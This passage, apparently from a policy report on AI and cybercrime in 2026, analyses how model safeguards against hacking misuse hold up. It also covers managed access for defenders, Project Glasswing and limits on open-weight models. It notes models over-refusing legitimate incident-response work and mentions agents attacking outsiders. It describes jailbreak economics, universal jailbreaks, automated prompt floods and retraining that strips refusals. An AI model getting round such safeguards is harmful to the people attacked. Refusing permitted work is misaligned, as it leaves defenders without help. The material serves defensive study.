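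Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system, even if only for internal use. The prosecution would not have to prove what the system or anyone at the company intended. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

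There are two main alternatives. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause no matter how careful the developers were, as the law already does with people who keep wild animals. Slabe supports this for compensation but thinks criminal punishment should depend on fault. Mihailis Diamantis, another legal scholar, would treat an AI's conduct as the company's own, much as American law treats an employee's. Slabe objects that this would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards and still require a court to find a guilty state of mind.

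Slabe's offence fits accidents in testing well, because one company controls the model, the harness and the machines. It could also apply to a provider whose customer uses a model to commit a crime, because it covers harm that an AI system causes or materially assists. The provider would then have to show that its safeguards were reasonable. This requirement could encourage better monitoring, but it could also lead providers to refuse more security work, as Anthropic's models did when Hugging Face's responders needed help.

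Criminal liability might also discourage the openness that the public record depends on. Anthropic found its three intrusions only by searching its own records, and a company that expected prosecution would have less reason to look. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour and punishing concealment more heavily than the original failure.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when several companies supply the parts of an agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model and runs it in another company's cloud. The Cairn campaign raises the same problem. A court could hold each supplier responsible only for what it could have known and stopped. The person who launched the agents is more clearly to blame, but nobody has publicly identified that person.

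## Keeping model safeguards effective against repeated attempts

Reporting duties and lawsuits mostly take effect after an attack. A provider's safeguards can stop one before it begins, but they have to hold against people who keep trying after a refusal. An attacker can see which requests the model refuses, reword them and try again, and software can do this thousands of times. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at AISI asking a model how to make a lethal mixture. When the model refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. Once someone finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, others can copy it.

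### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a safeguard misses a fraction p of harmful requests and attempts are independent. The chance that it blocks all n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Requests the safeguard misses | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
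| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A safeguard that misses one request in 1,000 will stop nearly everyone who tries once, but someone who tries 1,000 times will probably get through. If it missed only one in 10,000, the attacker would need ten times as many attempts for the same odds.

Bans limit how many attempts each account gets. If the provider bans an account after 20 blocked requests, and the safeguard misses one in 1,000 attempts, each account has a 2 per cent chance of success. An attacker with 50 accounts still gets 1,000 attempts and a 63 per cent chance. Bans help because 50 accounts cost money and leave more traces than one, though attackers who steal accounts avoid much of that cost.

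Rate limits slow an attacker down. If the provider allows each account ten risky requests a day, 1,000 attempts take 100 days from one account but two days from 50. The delay is useful if the provider uses it to find the attacker or improve the safeguard.

Real attempts are not independent. Resending a refused request will often bring another refusal, so the table overstates the danger from crude repetition. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more dangerous than the table suggests. The odds change most once an attacker finds a "universal" jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests of a given kind, because the attacker no longer faces odds of one in 1,000 each time. Testers therefore often measure a safeguard by the time or money it takes to find one.

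### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can remove material such as attack code from a model's training data. An attacker can't extract knowledge the model never learned by rewording a request. But security workers also lose access to that knowledge, and the developer can't restore it for vetted customers without training another version of the model.

Hacking ability is hard to remove from a model because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising with more training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding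 tasks.

To measure the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. It tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and gave each model three attempts to turn a flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
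|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it reduced the model's gain in score over K3 by only about a sixth, from 57 points to 47.5. A developer can therefore filter its data and still release a model far better at hacking than its last one, because the model learns much of the same skill from the rest of its training.

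Retrying could also offset some of the effect of filtering. If the three attempts were independent, a score of 81 per cent would mean that each attempt succeeded about 42 per cent of the time. The released model would then match the unfiltered model's score with four or five attempts instead of three. Some tasks are much harder than others, so the number of attempts needed is probably higher. Still, an attacker with an automated harness can easily make a few more.

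Moonshot wanted to ensure that its open weights did not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company, which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. The released model scored below the best closed models, and the cuts to its hacking ability put it below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. The cuts did little to slow attackers, because they could already download DeepSeek's model.

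### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This stops people who ask openly, and it works whichever harness sends the request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but 8.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts still get past Astra. If ten equally effective attempts were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 59 per cent against Astra and over 99 per cent against Sol. Ordinary customers' requests would get past the models far less often, because OpenAI tests with prompts designed to defeat them. The company also runs these tests without the classifiers that protect the commercial product, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

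OpenAI has a stricter test that accounts for retries. An automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and changes its approach after each answer. The model passes only if it withstands all n attacks. Astra also improved on earlier models on this test, although the attackers were quite different from those OpenAI used in training. This kind of score is more informative about persistent attackers than an average refusal rate, which can look excellent even when one attack in 50 succeeds.

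Refusals also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face's responders found in July. Better training can reduce this problem without making the model easier to misuse. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. But training can't teach a model to tell a criminal from an authorised tester who sends the same request.

Trained refusals become less effective over time because attackers keep looking for jailbreaks and sharing them, while the model stays the same until its developer retrains it.

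### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier can block a request that the model would have answered. It is also quicker to update than the model, because the provider can retrain it separately.

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. They had a language model generate examples of allowed and blocked content, then used these to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier checks each answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

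Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, looking for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to most of a list of forbidden questions. Nobody found one that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter one. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of customers' real requests than the unprotected model did, and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Because the testers attacked the early version, their failure is evidence for the method but doesn't directly show how well the lighter version would withstand human attackers.

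Anthropic's next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), ran a light check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needed more compute. Its classifiers read each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless by itself. The system used a fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on all traffic, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

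In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions with as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that a complete bypass is hard to find, but an attacker who needs only one of the eight answers has an easier job.

Both experiments dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction. Hacking is a harder case because security teams ask for attack code every day, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask for a nerve agent recipe. Even when the average refusal rate is 0.05 per cent, the rate can be much higher for the few customers who analyse malicious software for a living.

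Classifiers and refusals work better together if they fail on different requests. Suppose Astra's training misses 8.5 per cent of jailbreaks and a classifier misses 2 per cent. If their failures were unrelated, only 0.17 per cent would get past both. But a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier, so the combined rate is probably higher. Attackers can also automate the search for these shared weaknesses. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

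### Monitoring across sessions

Monitoring a whole account, or an agent's whole run, can reveal an attack whose individual steps look innocent, as GTG-1002's did.

Repeated attempts give the defender more chances to detect an attack. A monitor with only a 10 per cent chance of recognising each step of an attack will recognise at least one of 20 independent steps 88 per cent of the time. An agent needs many steps to carry out a whole break-in, and each attempt to get round a refusal adds another.

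When this kind of evidence leads OpenAI to assess an account as higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from it, and monitoring covers more of the account's history. Each suspicious failure then lowers the attacker's odds of success, whereas the odds in the table of repeated attempts stay constant. The attacker can reset these odds by switching to a new account or another provider.

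Legitimate users lose some privacy, since the provider has to keep and examine more of their activity. Mistakes are also more disruptive. A classifier's false alarm may block one answer, but if the provider wrongly marks a tester as high risk, it will refuse more of their requests on every later job. OpenAI warned at Astra's launch that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no direct connection to security.

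### Repairing a safeguard after somebody breaks it

If a safeguard will eventually fail, the provider can try to make each failure short. Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well this could work on the models of the time. They had a language model write many variations of an example jailbreak, then used these to improve the defences. The best of the five methods they compared trained a classifier on the new examples. With only one example of each kind of jailbreak, it cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks more than 240-fold and that of less familiar ones more than 15-fold, while modestly increasing refusals of harmless requests.

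These were large reductions, but attackers can still overcome them by trying repeatedly. After a 240-fold cut, a jailbreak that had worked 24 per cent of the time would work about once in 1,000 attempts, so an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The defenders in the experiment also had an example of the jailbreak to work from. A criminal who uses a jailbreak sparingly and tells nobody may be able to keep using it for much longer than one who posts it online.

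The US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak for hacking. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak, and the model returned almost three weeks later, on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Some of that time may have been spent getting the government's approval. Withdrawing the model stopped criminals from exploiting the flaw, but it also took the model away from legitimate customers, so a provider would rather repair a safeguard while the model stays in use. OpenAI has a response team working around the clock to do this.

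Fixes for jailbreaks also have to carry over to the next model. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports how many known jailbreaks the security company 0DIN got to work on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The suspension cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum. The drop suggests that Anthropic is getting better at blocking old methods, though the test doesn't measure how easy it is to find new ones. OpenAI also tests each model against the jailbreaks it has already found.

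### How long expert testers need

Expert testers are taking longer to bypass model safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of harmful request. The British government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. It adds that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way.

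The Star reported in May 2026 that AISI's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In what appears to be the same test, they found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, including those for agents working over several turns (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

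AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours. The security company Penligent notes that these jailbreaks kept working throughout long agent tasks and did not seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

A safeguard that takes experts a few hours to defeat is a serious obstacle for a novice but a small one for a state-backed group, which can spread that effort over months of attacks. Criminals might need longer than AISI, because they can be banned partway through, while a provider is unlikely to ban testers it invited. But criminals need only one success and can choose the easiest model to jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's head of testing said that some providers' latest models took about half an hour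 to jailbreak and others about five hours.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much it costs to jailbreak different models. It built a tool that automatically combined known jailbreak elements, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as hacking. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and finding one for hacking requests on Grok cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tool would cost more than $14,000.

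FAR.AI's estimates are compatible with AISI's results for GPT-5.6 because they assume an attacker who makes little effort and relies on the tool. AISI used experts who could invent new attacks, and OpenAI had blocked the ones they reported. The $14,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to spend. The low figures are more worrying because almost anybody could afford to spend that much. FAR.AI argues that the weaker providers could catch up by adopting defences that others already use. Until they do, a criminal whom Claude refuses can try Grok, which removes some of the benefit of Anthropic's work.

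### What users can undo once the weights are public

All these layers can work together only while the provider runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards trained into it, and can train the model further.

Refusals are easy to remove in this way. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that existing methods had struggled to make them last through more than a few dozen steps of harmful retraining. Some open-weight models comply with many harmful requests even without retraining. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, the model helped with attack code and hacking operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Of the 52 models in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious open-weight one refused fewer than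 half of the dangerous biology requests.

Filtering training data is harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* trained several models from scratch on data with material about biological threats removed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, but they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. This matters a great deal for agents, which can look up a published flaw as they work.

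Kimi's filtering may also be easier to reverse than that experiment suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. Moonshot applied its filtering in the later stages, so the model keeps whatever K3 learned about hacking at the start. Someone with suitable training exercises could try to restore the rest, although retraining a model with nearly three trillion parameters would be too expensive for most criminals. In October 2026, AISI similarly found that filtering worked on open-weight protein models and left their other abilities intact, but would not necessarily survive retraining. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such measures slow or deter attackers without blocking them.

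Attackers may see little need to retrain K3.1 Pro. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filtered model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so. Moonshot can filter its next model more strictly, but it cannot recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded since November.

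## Giving defenders a head start before strong models spread

The developer of a strong model can choose who gets it first. If defenders get it some months before criminals have anything as good, they can fix flaws that criminals would otherwise have found with it.

### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Defenders succeed if they finish their work within this time. For a software flaw, the work includes finding it, confirming that it is real, telling the software's maintainers, writing and testing a patch, and getting users to install it. A model that speeds up only the finding may not shorten the whole job by much.

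Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why such a gap exists in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford a model of any given ability, but the richest developers use the same efficiency to train something better. They therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later at lower cost. Pilz and his colleagues urged governments to prepare for this wider access.

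In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner turns this gap into a strategy. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards. She thinks such controls can work on whichever systems are the most expensive at the time, but work badly on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later, so a government that tried to block an ability permanently would have to watch more and more people and would still become less effective.

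Toner would use the buffer to train infrastructure operators, build defensive tools and plan how to recover from large attacks. To gain time, she suggests that developers delay wide release and that researchers forecast a capability earlier, so that defenders can start before anyone has demonstrated it. She concedes that the time may still be too short. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

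### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the idea into practice on 7 April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks mostly without human guidance. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from using it to find and exploit flaws. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. In the meantime, it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, as *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes.

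One of the flaws, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have fixed both.

Most of the eleven launch partners were large American technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, but they also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

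In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, inviting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

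### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not publish the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

It did publish one for open-source software, where it had used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects itself.

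| Stage | High or critical flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and as serious as estimated | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the model's findings that people checked, 91 per cent were real. The delay came afterwards, because somebody had to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix already existed and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, had to repair it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

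Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic notes that many reports were recent and that it may have missed patches that maintainers released unannounced. It also accepts that the low number reflects a real problem, because maintainers were already overloaded.

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but the true figure is probably higher, because such averages normally cover only flaws that have already been fixed, and the hard ones take longest. The backlog matters more than the time each patch takes. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws to maintainers and confirmed another 827 that it had not yet passed on. If maintainers had fixed 75 in the six weeks or so since the launch and continued at that pace, they would need about two more years to clear the rest. The pace should rise as they work through the early reports, but the model was also still finding more flaws.

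The Cloud Security Alliance counts flaws of every severity and finds an even lower patch rate of 6 per cent, with 97 patches for 1,596 reports to 281 projects. It also compares the 97 patches with the 10,000 flaws that partners found, and concludes that less than 1 per cent of all discoveries had been fixed. That comparison is misleading because the partners' flaws were in addition to the open-source ones, and Mozilla alone fixed 271.

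Security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he finds the lack of patches odd and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret. For many of them, it has published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, so outsiders can later check that it had those details at the time. But outsiders can't tell from a hash how serious a flaw is, so they still have to wait for the most important evidence.

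Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Anthropic's caution helped defenders very little, because attackers could already have found the same flaws with other models. Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos is better, although Mozilla was searching a different version of Firefox and may have searched harder.

Companies can move much faster when they repair their own code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They didn't have to find a volunteer or agree on a disclosure date. This suggests that defenders would gain more from help repairing open-source projects than from a model that finds more flaws. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for patching open-source software and automating more of the work. The fund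 consists of credits for using Claude, though, which don't pay for a maintainer's time.

### How long the head start lasts

Most of these defenders are trying to prepare before open-weight models catch up with the best models. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models lag by about eight months. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

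The lag has since been shorter on at least one measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks, became available for download in early November. That was about five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Breaking into a simulated network is a different task from finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, which is Project Glasswing's focus, so defenders may have longer for that work. But the agents in the Cairn campaign mostly needed to be able to break into networks.

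How much of the buffer a defender could use depended on when Anthropic let it in.

| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model from | Time before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | April or slightly earlier | About 7 months |
| Second group of partners | June at the earliest | Up to 5 months |
| Business customers, through Claude Security's scans | 21 August | About 2½ months |
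| Other vetted organisations and individuals | 6 October | About 1 month |

Software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. If they produce a patch sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 days more so that users can install it. If a flaw is reported on the first day of an eight-month buffer and fixed at the 90-day limit, users have five months to install the patch. If the report arrives in the seventh month, the buffer may end before the patch is ready. The vetted defenders who got access in October had time for a typical two-week repair, but not for a slow one or a long queue.

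These periods cover only the writing of a patch. Many of the intrusions described earlier used old flaws that the victims had never patched, so a patch finished by the last day of the buffer may protect few people. The head start is long enough for a well-staffed company to fix its own online service, where it controls every copy of the software, but probably too short for equipment in a hospital or a power plant, which the operator can't easily take out of use for an update.

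A jailbreak could also end defenders' head start early. Claude Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with blocks on hacking work, and the US government restricted it in June because of a jailbreak. While a jailbreak works, any customer who knows it has some of the abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for defenders.

### The current terms for vetted defenders

Managed access means offering a capable model only to vetted users. Anthropic began with a small group of partners, while OpenAI preferred to approve more organisations and vary the safeguards. The approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to many more applicants on 6 October, and by September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for its Daybreak scheme.

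OpenAI has become stricter with its strongest models. When it launched Astra, it let only a limited group of testers use the model's full hacking ability (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In November it offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work, to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI trained this model to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*), which should also reduce the risk of agents attacking outsiders, as they did in July.

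The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with those that OpenAI published in late November.

| Level of access | Main uses | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 people |
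| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people, after a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Organisations and individual adults |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests, research into flaws | Organisations, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

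Anthropic includes its newest Mythos model at every level and relaxes more safeguards at the higher ones. OpenAI keeps the ordinary safeguards on its newest Astra model unless an organisation has Daybreak Red. An independent researcher therefore gets more from Anthropic, at least on paper. Both companies warn that their safeguards will still block some legitimate requests.

Individuals who apply to Anthropic have to show a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team access needs proof of its work, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without either can instead show that it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and has recently done a job for a client. These checks would stop many impostors. They would not stop the criminal mentioned earlier, who said he had earned official rewards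 from companies he was also extorting. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch someone like him, so it normally requires members to let it keep their data.

Members must also protect their own access, because a stolen account with reduced safeguards would be very valuable to a hacker. Anthropic requires them to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. The seven-day rule alone would have shortened the theft by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who used one victim's key for about three weeks.

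Defense access covers the kind of work that Anthropic's models refused to do for Hugging Face in July. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days, but the agents had access to Hugging Face's internal data for only about 58 hours in total. A company that applies only after it finds an intruder may get its answer after the attack is over, so it should apply in advance.

### Defenders who are left out

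Even a large scheme reaches few of the organisations that criminals attack. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had invited about 200 by then.

Small organisations benefit when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs widely used software, but Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that access to a model would do much for a hospital, port or water utility with few security staff and many old systems. Such an organisation needs a tool that fits its equipment and somebody who knows how to run it. Security companies have little incentive to build such tools for customers with so little money. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government programme modelled on the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. It would choose which defenders to help first, pay for suitable tools and send engineers to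 install them. They cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on automatic patching for hospitals, with simulated hospitals to test it in.

Anthropic's main approach is to give defenders the model's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of a security product might receive a patch or an alert produced by Mythos, but could not ask Mythos to write an attack. This approach greatly reduces the need to vet each customer, so it could reach small organisations much sooner than direct access would. It also puts the model into products that many of them already have.

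OpenAI has promised more money, committing $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support, starting with American water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and similar organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target of using it all within six months, because the company expects AI attacks to become far more common in that time. The training is a sensible response to Ee and Kraprayoon's concern. However, much of the $1 billion consists of OpenAI's own products at prices it sets, and the sum is a poor guide to how many flaws anyone will repair. A utility with one overworked technician could use up a large credit finding problems it has no time to fix.

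### Companies that choose whom to protect

Managed access also gives private companies unusual influence over who can defend themselves. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the same company decides again.

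Anthropic's published reasons for refusing access are broad. In October, it wrote that it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions against misuse are reasonable, but they may exclude an honest hospital supplier in a country whose government Anthropic distrusts, even though criminals attack hospitals there too.

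However, someone has to choose who gets a model that is too dangerous to give to everyone, and governments may not choose better than its developer. The US restrictions in June covered not only Fable 5 but also Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic was reserving for defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research" (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

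When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually take over such work. If that body could also hear appeals, that would answer much of this objection. The other costs that Ee and Kraprayoon list would remain, such as slower access to useful technology for everybody else and fewer chances for outsiders to test a company's claims about its model.

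### Whether to restrict open-weight models

If open-weight models end the head start, one response is to restrict them. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reports that more than 50 technology companies backed an open letter defending open models.

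Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks because they are very hard to safeguard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But he opposed the ban because the people who carry out such attacks are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses. He called instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against companies that copy American models by collecting their answers in bulk, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

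The first two measures could lengthen the buffer. Amodei thinks that such copying can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, although Ee and Kraprayoon consider it extremely difficult to stop. The tests would restrict open models only if failing one blocked a release, and he doesn't specify in his statement whether it would. Forlini nevertheless counts him among those who say that governments may need to limit how people distribute and use open models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from such limits, so its argument should be examined closely, but downloaded models are difficult to monitor.

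A general test for such restrictions comes from Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They defend limits on who can use an AI capability when other measures are insufficient, the possible harm is high, and the limits can target misuse without hindering much legitimate use. They express the balance as a product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

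The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm a restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate value it destroys. Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a restriction does more good than harm if the result is above 1.

Much depends on targeting. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's legitimate uses are worth 50 times the harm criminals do with it, which makes the Value Ratio 0.02.

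| Restriction | Harm prevented | Legitimate value lost | Targetedness Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vet users who want help with hacking | 60% | 0.5% | 120 | 2.4 |
| Keep the whole model from everyone | 60% | 60% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Forbid lawful companies to use weights that are already public | 1% | 60% | 0.017 | 0.0003 |

Vetting passes easily in this example. Withholding the model from everyone fails, but would pass if the harm were twice the value of legitimate use, as it might be for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. Even then, the ban on lawful companies would fail, with a result of about 0.03, because criminals would ignore it, which is Amodei's objection.

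A developer can vet users only while it keeps the weights private. Anderljung and Hazell make the same point about early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter users could disable by deleting a few lines of code. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore realistically release it, release a weakened version, as Moonshot did, or hold it back.

Toner argues that holding back a strong model works only for a while. Once another developer publishes an equally capable model, the restriction prevents almost no misuse. She still supports limited delays, and values the current pattern in which open models follow the best closed ones after months or years. She disagrees with supporters of restriction mainly when they promise a permanent solution rather than a delay. The evidence from 2026 suggests that one company or country can offer a delay at most, because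 a rival may already have published a stronger model, as DeepSeek had when Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro.

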